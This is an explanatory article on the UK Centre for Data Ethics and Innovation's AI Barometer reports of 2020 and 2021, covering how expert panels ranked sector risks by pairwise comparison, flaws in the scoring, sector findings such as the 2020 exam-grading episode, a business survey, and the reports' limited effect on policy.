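# The CDEI AI Barometer: the UK government's sector-by-sector scan of AI risks, 2020–2021

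## Why the CDEI built the Barometer and how it ranked risks

The AI Barometer was a pair of reports on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and data use in the United Kingdom. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's expert body on data and AI, published the first in June 2020, covering five sectors, and the second in December 2021, covering three more. The CDEI assembled panels of specialists, showed them short descriptions of things that might go wrong in the next few years, and used their judgements to rank the risks. It also asked how AI and data use could benefit each sector and what was hindering those benefits.

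### The CDEI and its remit

The government announced the CDEI in its Autumn Budget of 2017. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, welcomed the news and noted that it and the Royal Society had called for a national body on data governance in June 2017. In *Huge boost to UK’s data capability*, published in June 2018, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport named Roger Taylor as the first chair. Taylor had co-founded Dr Foster, a company that analysed healthcare data, and had led advisory bodies, including the exams regulator Ofqual. On the same day, the government opened a consultation on the CDEI's role, in which it said the CDEI would not itself regulate data or AI.

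The consultation drew over 100 responses. Some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge bad practice. The department's reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), kept both ethics and innovation as aims. The department set the CDEI up as one of its advisory committees, with civil servants as staff and a board of outside experts, and said it intended to give the body a statutory basis later. In the meantime the CDEI had no separate legal existence. Its only leverage over ministers was the department's promise to answer substantive recommendations within six months.

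The CDEI's terms of reference required it to analyse and anticipate risks and opportunities, identify good practice, and advise the government on where to act. The first duty included scanning for new technologies and reviewing existing regulation for gaps. In its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019), the CDEI promised a comparative analysis of opportunities and risks, with initial results by autumn 2019. The Barometer appears to be that analysis, several months late. Taylor's foreword to the CDEI's *AI Barometer Report* (2020) opens with the duty to scan for risks and opportunities and to find gaps in the national response. The CDEI argued that the exercise was needed because there was so much commentary on AI, some of it sensational, that policymakers could not easily tell which issues most needed their attention. It had done the underlying research before the COVID-19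 pandemic.

### What counted as a risk

The CDEI used "AI and data-driven technology" to mean technology that involved collecting and using data, data analytics, machine learning and other forms of AI. This definition was broad, so the lists included risks that don't require machine learning, such as organisations keeping personal data for longer than they need it and public bodies sharing data with companies without understanding its commercial value.

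The CDEI also counted underuse as a risk, meaning the loss of public benefit when AI or data could help but nobody uses it. Algorithmic bias, the unfair treatment of particular groups by an automated or computer-supported decision, came up in almost every sector. A barrier is a condition, such as poor data or unclear regulation, that stops people from reducing a risk or gaining a benefit.

The CDEI borrowed some terms from risk management. A harm is an injury, damage or other bad effect on people or on the working of a system. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and a risk is the probability that a hazard will result in harm. In practice, the CDEI used "risk" more loosely, to mean an event or state of affairs that could hurt someone, with both a likelihood and an impact. Panellists had to judge how likely each risk was, which would make little sense if a risk were itself a probability.

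### Sectors, panels and risk statements

The CDEI chose five sectors: finance, criminal justice, energy and utilities, health and social care, and digital and social media. It wanted them to differ in their use of personal data, digital maturity, mix of public and private provision, and regulation. It organised the Barometer by sector rather than by technology because the same kind of algorithm can matter much more when it diagnoses a disease than when it recommends a video. Policymakers and regulators are also familiar with sectors.

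For each sector, the CDEI assembled a panel of about 25 to 30 people, spreading its invitations evenly across the public sector, regulators, technology developers, academia, civil society and the industry concerned. The 2020 report gives the total as over 100 experts, while a CDEI blog post from the same month, *An overview of the CDEI's AI Barometer* (2020), gives it as over 120. The organisations the CDEI thanked for help, on the panels or in its wider research, included the Metropolitan Police, the civil liberties group Liberty, Facebook, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. The CDEI chose panel members for balance rather than at random, so the results cannot be taken to represent the views of British experts in general.

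CDEI staff read the policy and research literature and interviewed specialists. They tried to list every credible risk, however unlikely, and leave the sorting to the panels. This typically produced around 25 risks and 10 opportunities per sector, though the chart for digital and social media has 22 risks and the one for health and social care has 30.

Staff then wrote a risk statement of a sentence or two for each risk. They used the "bowtie" model from risk management, a diagram with the harmful event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Each statement was meant to describe the event, with just enough about its causes and consequences to make it clear without steering the reader. Staff left out most risks that only involved breaking the law, such as deliberate breaches of data protection rules. They merged statements that had a similar cause or called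 for a similar response. For example, an algorithm can be opaque because it is technically complicated or because its owner keeps it secret, but the CDEI treated these as one risk because a standard for explaining decisions might address both.

Some of these drafting choices directly affected the ranking. If the CDEI had split opacity into two risks, each would have been ranked separately. No one could add a risk after the survey opened. The CDEI tested the statements on experts beforehand, including some panel members, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

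When a risk appeared in several sectors, staff worded it almost identically in each, changing little except the example. The 2020 summary table lists 19 of these common risks and rates each as higher, medium or lower in each sector.

### The two surveys

Ranking 25 risks directly is a hard task, so the CDEI used pairwise comparison. Panellists saw two statements at a time and chose one. Each panel had two online surveys, one on which event was more likely and one on which would do more harm, both over a three-year horizon. In the CDEI's own example from criminal justice, a panellist had to say which of these was more likely in the next three years:

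- people gaming the algorithmic systems used in justice, for instance by manipulating the input data to raise or lower an offender's risk score;
- a lack of clear legal responsibility for justice decisions made with algorithmic tools, which makes those decisions difficult to challenge.

This pair could be hard to compare because gaming is something a person does on a particular occasion, while unclear legal responsibility is a standing condition that a panellist might well think already existed in 2020. The CDEI foresaw this problem and told panellists that if two risks seemed equally likely, perhaps because both were already happening, they should choose the one whose impact would come sooner. As a result, likelihood scores near the top of a list may partly measure how soon people would feel the effects.

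The method comes from psychology and is now common in education research. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, use the example of weights. People's estimates of how heavy a single object is vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. Choosing between two things also cancels out differences in strictness, because a panellist who thinks everything is dangerous still has to pick one.

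### From choices to scores

The CDEI ran the surveys on No More Marking, a platform that schools use to assess pupils' writing. It described the platform's algorithm as open source and did not give the formula. The evidence points to the Bradley–Terry model, which Jones and Davies present as the usual choice for such data and which *Comparative Judgement Practical*, a training exercise, applies to decisions downloaded from the same platform. The model gives every statement a score. If statement A has score *a* and statement B has score *b*, the probability that a panellist chooses A over B is

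P(A over B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Software starts from each statement's wins and losses and adjusts the scores until they fit the panellists' choices as closely as possible.

In an invented example with three risks, panellists compare A with B twenty times and choose A fifteen times. They compare B with C twenty times and split evenly. Nobody compares A with C. The best-fitting scores put A 1.10 above B, because e^1.10 is about 3 and 3/(1 + 3) is 0.75, and give B and C the same score. The model therefore predicts that panellists would choose A over C three times in four. A pairwise survey can thus rank a long list without asking every person about every pair.

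The raw scores average zero and can be negative. According to No More Marking's *What are scaled scores?*, the platform typically converts them to a scale from 0 to a chosen maximum, such as 100. No More Marking's *How is a scaled score calculated?* explains that the scores are stretched and then shifted so that the lowest statement gets the chosen minimum and the highest gets the maximum. In the invented case, A would get 100 and B and C would both get 0, even though a quarter of the choices between A and B went to B. A relative score of 0 in the Barometer therefore means that the risk fared worst against the others in its list, and the CDEI warned readers not to read it as no risk at all.

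### How much data lay behind a ranking

About 17 to 20 members of each panel answered the surveys, perhaps two thirds of its members. They made over 4,700 choices across all ten surveys, or about 470 per survey. A list of 25 risks has 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 / 2), so the panel judged each pair about one and a half times on average. A single panellist made only about 24 to 28 choices per survey, and so compared less than a tenth of the possible pairs.

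The number of comparisons was adequate by the standards of the method. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons per item, which would be 250 for 25 risks, and the highest figure they mention is seventeen, or 425. The number of respondents is more of a worry, because the 17 to 20 people came from six kinds of organisation. That left about three for each kind, far too few to show whether, say, industry and civil society ranked the risks differently.

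The CDEI also published a reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistent the answers were with one another. It averaged 0.77 over the ten surveys and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The CDEI considered 0.6 usable, 0.7 good and 0.8 excellent, and called its average very good.

The Barometer's reliability score was probably scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from estimation error. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of comparative judgements and advised a threshold of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. The Barometer's average falls just short of 0.8. For comparison, when judges in *Comparative Judgement Practical* compared eight PDF files showing the numbers 1 to 8, a task that left little room for doubt, the reliability was 0.89.

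A reliability of 0.77 means that error accounts for 23% of the variation in scores. If we assume, for illustration, that a survey's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical error is about 12 points on a single score and about 17 on the gap between two scores. With errors of that size, we can trust the difference between the top and bottom of a list but not the order of third and fifth place.

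Some platforms use earlier answers to choose each new pair, so that closely matched items are compared. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this can push the reliability figure above 0.8 even when the choices are random. Wheadon worked for No More Marking itself. The CDEI did not describe how the platform selected its pairs, so it is hard to say whether this problem applies to the Barometer.

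Even a perfect figure would show only that the panellists agreed. They could all be wrong if they had read the same alarming headlines, and the CDEI said that it had collected perceptions of risk rather than actual levels of risk. A low figure could equally reflect honest disagreement between people with different interests.

### Problems with the scores

Each score ranks a risk only against the others on its sector's list, so scores would run from near 0 to near 100 whether a sector's risks were all mild or all grave. Algorithmic bias rates as "higher" in both finance and criminal justice because each panel put it above most of the other risks on its own list, which doesn't mean that bias is equally likely or equally damaging in the two sectors. The summary table of common risks shows the sectors side by side, which makes it very easy to misread the ratings as comparable across sectors.

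"Impact" was also too broad. The CDEI defined it as the degree of harm an event would cause, but the statements ranged from damage to individuals, such as an unfair court sentence, to damage to institutions, such as a loss of public trust. Panellists said in the workshops that they had no common measure for weighing one against the other. Some also had trouble distinguishing likelihood from frequency. For example, a harm might be certain to occur but only in 1% of cases, or be unlikely to occur but affect half of them if it did.

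The combined score has a more basic flaw. The CDEI multiplied each risk's likelihood score by its impact score to find the top risks overall. Multiplying makes sense when zero means none, as with a true probability and a cost in pounds. On the Barometer's scales, zero is only the score of the least-chosen risk, and moving the zero point can change the ranking. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the CDEI's data.

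| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Combined score | Combined score with 50 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 2,700 | 11,200 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 3,025 | 11,025 |

B leads on the original scale and A leads on the shifted one, though the panellists' choices are the same in both. The distortion is worst for risks at the bottom of a list. A risk with a likelihood score of 0 gets a combined score of 0 even if the panel judged it the most harmful of all, so multiplying the scores handles rare disasters poorly. Adding them would keep the ranking the same when the zero point shifts (120 for A and 110 for B, or 220 and 210), but the ranking would still depend on how far each scale had been stretched.

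The choice of zero point can change the order of two risks only when one scores higher on likelihood and the other on impact. A risk that scores higher on both will have the higher combined score wherever the zero lies. The CDEI also published separate top fives for likelihood and for impact, which are a better starting point for a reader who wants to know why a risk ranked high.

### The workshops and the vote on opportunities

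The CDEI wanted the scores to provoke discussion and did not treat them as final. It brought each panel together for a half-day workshop of about 20 to 30 people, most of whom had taken the surveys. They challenged the results, then discussed three of the risks that had scored high on both likelihood and impact. The health panel had ranked inaccurate AI systems surprisingly low, which led to a long discussion of why. CDEI staff did further research afterwards to check what participants had claimed. A rough ranking is good enough for choosing what to discuss, since placing a risk two places too high wastes only a little meeting time, but the published top-five lists require more accurate scores.

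In the same workshops, panellists rated the opportunities by a different method. They amended and added to the CDEI's list, then voted live on how large each benefit might be and how hard it would be to achieve. They rated each opportunity separately, so they never had to choose which of two mattered more. Votes on any one opportunity also varied widely, and the average of widely spread votes tends to fall in the middle. If half a panel gives a benefit 2 out of 10 and the other half gives it 8, it scores 5, the same as if everyone had given it 5.

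Many opportunities did end up near the centre of the chart. Panellists also voted on some statements that colleagues had written minutes before, and the CDEI admitted there was not enough time to make sure everyone understood them. It thought pairwise comparison might have worked better, but struggled to find a platform that could run it live and report on reliability. The Barometer's division of opportunities into easier and harder to achieve therefore rests on weaker data than the risk rankings.

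The CDEI listed several changes it might make. It would look into surveying many more people and adjusting for balance afterwards, which would help with the three-voices problem. It also considered using a Delphi exercise to write the risk statements together with the panels. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer in rounds and revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's views. Panellists proposed checking for coherence, meaning whether someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Surveys of the 2020 size would have allowed few such checks, because a panellist who judged 25 random pairs from a list of 25 risks would, on average, have met all three pairs of only about one of the 2,300 possible trios.

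## The 2021 edition: recruitment, transport, education and a survey of businesses

The CDEI published the second Barometer on 17 December 2021. It covered recruitment and workforce management, transport and logistics, and education, three sectors that the COVID-19 pandemic had hit hard. Recruitment and much office work had moved online, and schools had taught remotely for long periods.

The core method stayed the same as in 2020. According to the CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021), over 80 panellists from industry, civil society, academia and government answered a comparative survey, and the results fed into workshops. That is about 27 people per sector, close to the size of the 2020 panels. Opportunities were rated by live vote in 2020 but through a panel survey in 2021, according to the CDEI's notes to the 2021 charts. This probably gave panellists more time to think. The CDEI also commissioned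 a separate survey of businesses, which let readers compare the panels' views with those of firms for the first time.

The CDEI's *Addressing barriers to responsible innovation* (2021), a blog post from the same day, reports as its main finding on opportunities that many of the most promising were also among the hardest to achieve. Panellists expected trouble wherever a tool had to fit into a complex system, such as long-term planning, or make a qualitative judgement about a person, such as how productive someone is. The CDEI had found something similar in 2020, when the best opportunities tended to involve complex data about individuals and coordination between organisations.

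### Recruitment and workforce management

The recruitment panel considered the two most significant risks to be algorithms entrenching human bias in decisions about hiring and managing people, and the effect of increased monitoring at work.

The CDEI's *AI Barometer Part 3* (2021) traces much of the bias to historical data. If an employer has tended to prefer men, a system trained on its past decisions can learn the same preference. Hiding each applicant's sex may not help, because the system can pick up other details associated with sex. The harm can also build up over several stages. Suppose a neurodivergent applicant is 10% less likely than an equally good rival to get through each of three stages: the targeted advert, the sifting of CVs and the video interview. Her chance of getting through all three is 27% lower (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73), though an audit of any one stage would show only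 a 10% gap.

Monitoring tools ranged from keystroke logging and location tracking to software marketed as scoring an employee's "engagement". The panel doubted that many of these scores measured what vendors said they did. A system that counts sick leave as a sign of low engagement will mark down people with a chronic illness. Even an accurate measure can hurt workers. Some warehouses reward staff for beating their picking times, then use the faster times to set the next target, which makes the job harder.

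Panellists also pointed out that applicants and employees bear most of the direct risks but have the least say in the tools' design and use. Employers buy the software, and its developers often have little contact with the people it assesses. Consent does little to correct this, because an employee who objects to monitoring usually has to find another employer. In March 2021 Amazon asked delivery drivers in the United States to agree to facial recognition and the collection of biometric and location data, or lose their jobs. UK data protection law requires consent to be freely given, which is hard to show when employers ask it of their own staff.

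The CDEI included a case where workers had more influence. In December 2020 Royal Mail and the Communication Workers Union ended a two-year dispute with an agreement that covered new scanning and scheduling technology and included protections for staff. This suggests that the imbalance comes from how workers are organised as well as from the technology. The example is less encouraging for gig workers, who have less secure jobs and are particularly likely to be monitored.

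Outside pressure can also change a product. After a campaign group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, the recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its video interviews. HireVue said an audit had found no bias, but that the visual analysis predicted job performance far less well than the rest of its assessment. The panel's worry about scientific validity was therefore practical, since applicants had already taken a test that HireVue later judged not worth keeping.

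The opportunities that the panel rated as most valuable but hardest to achieve would mainly benefit workers. The most significant was using data to audit whether hiring and management decisions were fair, which few products on the market offered. Recruitment tools in general looked easier, because hiring follows a fairly standard process. But a fair CV-scoring system would need examples that correctly valued qualifications and experience from many different backgrounds, and someone would first have to decide how to value them.

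The panel saw unclear governance as the greatest barrier. An employer using these tools had to follow data protection, equality, employment and human rights law, much of which depends on past court cases. One developer of recruitment software said that firms had to be "detectives in case law". Small firms suffered most, because checking a product against four bodies of law costs a firm with twenty employees nearly as much as one with two thousand.

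### Transport and logistics

Transport firms already used AI and data in some of the broadest and most advanced ways of any sector, according to a summary of the report by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Most of this use was within individual supply chains, such as a supermarket's. The larger gains, above all lower carbon emissions, would require operators to connect road, rail, air and shipping systems. The CDEI also hoped data could help goods move more smoothly across borders.

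Connecting the systems would give attackers more ways in. It would also be unclear who should pay, since cleaner air benefits everyone in a city but earns little for the firm that developed the routing software. And a company that gathers data from the whole network could gain an advantage that no rival can match. Panellists said some rail contracts had already let contractors benefit from analysing public bodies' data, for instance to improve scheduling, while the public bodies missed out.

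The panel's most distinctive argument was that in transport, a person may not have time to take over when an automated system fails, though this is a common safeguard. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and work out what is wrong will travel over 150 metres before doing anything. The same difficulty arises in managing a railway, where a controller may have to take over many decisions at once and make them much more slowly than the automated system did. So a rule that a human must always be able to step in may offer little protection unless the system can also reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping the vehicle.

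### Education and the exam grades of August 2020

The education panel met after the well-known failure of an algorithm used to grade students in England. England had cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each student would have got in each subject and to rank the students. The teachers' grades were much more generous than previous years' results, so Ofqual adjusted them with a statistical model.

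For most large classes, the model used the teachers' rank order and ignored the grades they had proposed. It took the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades from the top of the ranking down. If a school's students had rarely earned an A* in physics, its best physics student had little chance of one, however good she was. Very small classes gave too little data for this, so Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades, which were generous. Private schools have more small classes, so they did better.

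When students received their A-level results on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the ones their teachers had given. Students protested, and on 17 August Ofqual and the government abandoned the adjusted grades. Each student got the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The model had kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Ofqual wanted, but it did so by tying students' grades to their schools' past results.

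Roger Taylor chaired both Ofqual and the CDEI at the time. The CDEI had published the first Barometer only two months earlier, and education was not among the five sectors it covered. Taylor left Ofqual at the end of 2020. Edwina Dunn was the CDEI's interim chair by the time the second edition appeared, according to its press release, *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation*.

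The CDEI's *AI Barometer Part 5* (2021), which covers education, says remarkably little about the episode and names neither Ofqual nor the 2020 grades. It refers to "controversial use cases of algorithms in assessments" as one reason for low trust, and mentions exam bodies that had paused work on new technology because of public concern. It also warns that historical results from different socioeconomic groups could produce unfair outcomes, which comes close to describing what happened. The panel recommended that data-driven systems should not be the sole basis for a student's grade. Ofqual's model would arguably have met that condition, because teachers supplied the rank order. A closer look at the case could have shown that what matters is how much human judgement can change the result.

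The panel ranked algorithmic bias highest for both likelihood and impact. Privacy was another concern. Parents often consent to data collection under a school's general terms and may not know what a supplier does with the data. By contrast, researchers who want records from the government's National Pupil Database must explain in each request which data they will use and why.

Panellists also argued that education technology tends to automate what is easy to automate, which may not be what teaches best. Many products mark multiple-choice maths quizzes because a program can do this instantly, but fewer attempt the much harder task of helping a teacher understand why a pupil's history essay goes wrong. Schools that buy what is available may end up setting more quizzes because the software handles them well. In 2021 most automated marking systems could not follow a written argument. Large language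 models have since weakened that objection, but another of the panel's objections still applies. Teachers learn what their pupils understand by reading their work, and they may lose that knowledge if they hand over the marking.

The panel thought personalised learning could be enormously valuable and might improve social mobility, but considered it very immature. It saw more promise in tools that cut teachers' paperwork or checked how consistently human examiners marked. Schools had trouble finding good products because they bought separately and in small quantities, and no formal scheme tested vendors' claims. Some schools bought one product after another and discarded each when it didn't meet their needs. Access to devices was another obstacle, and the CDEI cited a 2019 official study that found 700,000 people aged 11 to 18 had no computer or tablet at home for online learning.

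### Risks common to the three sectors

The CDEI listed four top risks shared by all three sectors: algorithmic bias, low accuracy, consent that did not give people real control over their data, and a lack of transparency about how organisations used AI and data. The 2020 list was similar. Research Live's *More needs to be done to increase AI adoption, CDEI says*, a trade news report on the first edition, mentions bias, the difficulty of explaining algorithmic decisions and the failure to seek meaningful consent.

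Low accuracy is the notable addition, especially since the 2020 health panel had ranked inaccurate systems surprisingly low. The sectors and panels were different, and the scores only compare risks within a sector, so the change doesn't show that AI had become less accurate in eighteen months. A more likely explanation is that the newer panels were looking at vaguer targets. A hospital can eventually find out whether a scan showed a tumour, and its doctors are used to uncertain tests, whereas an employer may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

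### The Business Innovation Survey

The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 965 firms in eight sectors between March and May 2021, mostly by telephone. The CDEI's *Business Innovation Survey 2021* divides them into 101 vendors, 176 users and 688 non-users. Vendors were firms whose main activities included supplying AI or data-driven technology. Users had put the technology into their processes or products or were piloting it.

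| Sector | Firms interviewed | Vendors | Users | Users with extensive deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital and communications | 128 | 30% | 21% | 5% |
| Retail | 184 | 4% | 19% | 8% |
| Manufacturing | 235 | 9% | 19% | 3% |
| Energy and utilities | 27 | 7% | 19% | 4% |
| Financial services | 47 | 11% | 18% | 4% |
| Transport and logistics | 96 | 9% | 13% | 4% |
| Education | 134 | 7% | 13% | 5% |
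| Healthcare | 114 | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| All | 965 | 10% | 17% | 5% |

The CDEI highlighted healthcare in its press release. The sector had the lowest share of users but the highest share of extensive users, at 10%, or about eleven firms. All were private, because the survey excluded the NHS. The analysts did not mark any sector differences in extensive use as statistically significant. The figure for energy users represents about five firms. The clearest result is that digital and communications firms were far more likely than others to be vendors.

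The survey also asked what was holding firms back. Each percentage below is a share of the group at the top of its column.

| Barrier | Users (176) | Vendors (101) | Non-users planning to adopt (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funds | 44% | 48% | 40% |
| Limited technology capabilities | 43% | 28% | 32% |
| Low digital maturity among customers | 34% | 55% | 32% |
| Access to quality data | 23% | 28% | 24% |
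| Uncertainty about regulation or legal responsibility | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| Concerns about bias | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| Negative publicity and public attitudes | 8% | 19% | 1% |

The CDEI's publicity reported some of these numbers imprecisely. Its blog post described the 43% as "low digital and data maturity" and called it the most prominent barrier for regular users, although the survey's wording was "limited technology capabilities" and lack of funds ranked slightly higher. The press release gave the 43% and 23% as shares of "businesses", when they were shares of the 176 users. The same applies to the 70% who wanted more legal guidance on collecting, using and sharing data. Only 51 firms had deployed the technology extensively in their processes. Of these, 78% wanted that guidance and 87% wanted free or subsidised legal support, but with a group that small, the 78% could easily be out by ten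 points in either direction.

Another 533 non-users had no plans to adopt AI, and 62% of them saw limited benefits for their business. Legal guidance would do little to persuade them, but it mattered more to firms already using AI, which had specific decisions to make about data.

The survey and the panels differed on bias and trust. The panels considered bias a leading risk, yet only 8% of users called it a barrier, and only about a third had asked vendors to prove that their technology had been audited for bias or other faults. The panels could still be right, because the survey asked firms what limited their own use, and a firm can use a biased hiring tool for years without losing money. One would expect this gap if, as the recruitment panel argued, the people who choose the tools are not the ones most at risk from them. The survey gave less support to the CDEI's view that low trust was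 a key barrier to innovation. Few users worried about public attitudes, and users were almost evenly split on whether campaigns to improve public trust would be useful.

### Later figures on AI use

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy since 2023, ran a larger survey between February and May 2025. Its *AI Adoption Research*, based on 3,500 telephone interviews, found that 16% of businesses were using AI. Compared with the CDEI's figure of 17% in 2021, this might suggest that adoption had not grown in four years.

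The two surveys measured different things, however. The CDEI counted data-driven technology as well as AI, and it put vendors in a separate group. Including them would bring the 2021 total to 27%. It surveyed firms with at least ten employees in eight selected sectors. The analysts weighted the answers by firm size within each sector but did not weight the sectors against one another, so the overall figure depends partly on how many firms Ipsos MORI interviewed in each. They warned that the figure did not represent all firms. DSIT weighted its results by both size and sector, which makes its 16% a better estimate for the whole economy. That figure may still be too low, because interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know that colleagues are using chatbots without permission.

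More recent Office for National Statistics (ONS) data show faster growth in at least one of the Barometer's sectors. *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May 2026 that 27.1% of transport and storage businesses used AI, up from 16.1% in December. The CDEI's 2021 figures for transport and logistics were 13% users and 9% vendors. The change between the two ONS readings is better evidence of growth than the difference between the ONS and CDEI figures, though a rise of eleven points in a few months may partly reflect which firms answered.

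## What UK policy did with the Barometer, and what replaced it

The Barometer had no legal force. The CDEI used it in its own planning, but there is little evidence that anyone else did.

### Documented uses

In the web version of the first edition, *CDEI AI Barometer* (2020), the CDEI said it would promote the findings to policymakers, regulators, industry and researchers over the following months. It would also use them to plan its own work, looking for barriers whose removal would bring the greatest gains. Taylor had already cited the findings in May 2020, when the board discussed the CDEI's bid for money in the autumn Spending Review. According to the minutes, he said that the Barometer had identified barriers to ethical AI and that the CDEI could help remove some of them. The board liked the approach but wanted to know more precisely what the CDEI would do.

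Taylor drew on the barriers, which came from the workshops and further research. The risk rankings, which took ten surveys to produce, do not appear in the minuted discussion.

A year later, the CDEI's *Two year review* (2021) said that the Barometer and two other pieces of research had "significantly informed data ethics discussions across government and industry", but gave no example. The review cites the Barometer once, to support the statement that poor access to data is a significant barrier to innovation. Data sharing then became one of the CDEI's three priorities for the coming year, alongside AI assurance and innovation in the public sector. This is the closest link between a Barometer finding and a decision about what to work on, though the government's National Data Strategy of September 2020 was also pushing the CDEI towards data sharing.

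The review is much more specific about the CDEI's two commissioned studies, one on online targeting and one on algorithmic bias. It says that the draft Online Safety Bill adopted the spirit of the targeting recommendations, and that work on a transparency standard for public bodies followed the bias review. Much of the difference is probably that both studies made recommendations, and the department had promised to answer substantive ones. The minutes for May 2021 mention the government's draft response to them. The Barometer contained little for the department to answer, because its table of example actions, such as investing in core national datasets and requiring independent audits, did not assign them to anyone.

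In September 2021 the Office for AI, the UK government's AI policy unit, published the *National AI Strategy*. Its chapter on governance refers to the bias review and promises an "AI assurance roadmap" from the CDEI, but does not cite the Barometer. The chapter raises two concerns that the Barometer's panellists had also raised, that regulators overlap and that problems fall between them. CDEI staff were helping with that part of the strategy and may have contributed the point, though others could easily have reached it independently.

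The Barometer is also linked through CDEI staff to the AI regulation white paper of March 2023, which asked existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields. According to the minutes of a January 2022 board meeting, staff told the board which parts of the white paper they were helping to shape. A UK Parliament committee on AI and human rights later heard that one witness, Michael Birtwistle, had written the Barometer and led the CDEI team advising on the government's AI governance publications. He probably remembered what the Barometer's panels had told him, but his introduction at the hearing mentioned the Barometer only as part of his career and used none of its findings.

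Other CDEI work got a warmer reception in Parliament. Lord Evans, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, welcomed the assurance roadmap by name in the *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

### Work the CDEI presented as answering the barriers

When the CDEI published the second edition, its blog post listed several projects as "already helping" with the barriers. Because these projects were already under way, they are hard to credit to the new findings.

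One was guidance on using AI in hiring, which the CDEI developed with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a trade body for recruitment firms. Guidance for a single industry is a sensible response to the panel's complaint about unclear law, but a weak one if an employer doesn't want to follow it. By September 2023 the CDEI was updating its advice on buying, developing and deploying AI in recruitment. In March 2024 DSIT published *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, which was also guidance.

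The assurance roadmap was more ambitious, setting out how a market in AI assurance could develop. Assurance means checking a system and giving other people reason to rely on the result, as an auditor does with a company's accounts. Without it, a firm buying software to sift CVs must either test the product for bias itself or trust the vendor. The October 2021 minutes mention agreed standards, a wider range of providers and a shortage of skills as areas for action.

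Auditors are of little use if buyers don't ask for audits, and only about a third of AI users in the 2021 business survey had asked for them. In October 2022, members of the CDEI's board suggested that regulation might persuade some firms to ask and competition might persuade others. The CDEI continued to work on the supply of assurance, and by September 2023 it had published a collection of assurance techniques and was developing two tools. The AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT took over the work in January 2025.

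The CDEI's third project was an algorithmic transparency standard for public bodies, developed with the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office. A body using an algorithmic tool publishes a standard record of what the tool does and how it affects decisions. This gives no one a new right to challenge a decision, but it lets people find out that a tool is in use, which they need to know before they can challenge it. In February 2024 the government said it would require all its departments to use the standard, and the work moved to the Government Digital Service in 2025. The standard still doesn't cover private employers or banks, although the Barometer's panels had criticised secrecy in companies as well as in public bodies.

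The National AI Strategy had committed the government to the roadmap and the transparency standard three months before the second edition appeared. The first edition could have contributed, since its table of example actions included public disclosure and independent audit. But the bias review made a more detailed case for both five months later, and the CDEI traced the standard to that review. The Barometer probably helped make the case for this work, but there is no good reason to think the work depended on it.

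### Laws with other origins

The 2020 panel on digital and social media put manipulation through targeted content, the market power of platforms and addictive design among its top risks. Parliament later passed two laws related to these problems. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition regulator set rules for the most powerful digital firms.

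Neither the online safety law nor the digital markets law originated with the Barometer. The government had set out its plans for online safety in a white paper in April 2019, and in May 2020, a month before the Barometer came out, the CDEI's board was already advising staff to follow the coming bill closely. The digital markets law goes back to *Unlocking digital competition*, the economist Jason Furman's review for the Treasury, published in March 2019. The planned laws may even have influenced the Barometer, because panellists who knew that the government was planning to legislate against a problem had one more reason to rank it highly.

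### Why there was no third edition

The CDEI originally expected to repeat the exercise. In January 2020 the board agreed that ranking risks was valuable but needed adequate resources. In April 2020 members discussed how long the Barometer would remain current, how often to update it and whether to link it to similar projects abroad. In the first edition, the CDEI promised to expand the Barometer within twelve months, but the expansion took eighteen months.

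The CDEI does not appear to have announced a third edition or explained why there wasn't one. It seems, from its minutes, to have lost interest in this kind of work. Felicity Burch, who became executive director in August 2021, told the board a month after the second edition that she wanted joint projects with lasting, practical effects. By April 2022 the CDEI was organising its work into programmes with defined outcomes, beginning with AI assurance. In October 2022 the board reviewed its ambitions up to 2025, and the minutes do not mention the Barometer.

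A plausible explanation is that the CDEI had chosen which problems to work on by 2022, and a ranking is most useful to an organisation that is still choosing. Taylor made a related point when he left in July 2021, saying the debate had moved on from finding the right principles to putting them into practice. Lack of money is a less convincing explanation, because the CDEI's annual budget grew from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22, and its staff from 3 in 2018 to 46 in 2021.

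### The end of the CDEI

By 2023 ministers were more interested in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The government drew on CDEI staff to help prepare for the international AI Safety Summit it was to host at Bletchley Park that November. At the advisory board's last meeting, on 5 September, members complained that "AI safety" was ambiguous. Staff replied that for the summit it meant long-term risks from frontier AI, according to the minutes. Members also worried that the transparency work would lose momentum while its staff were busy elsewhere.

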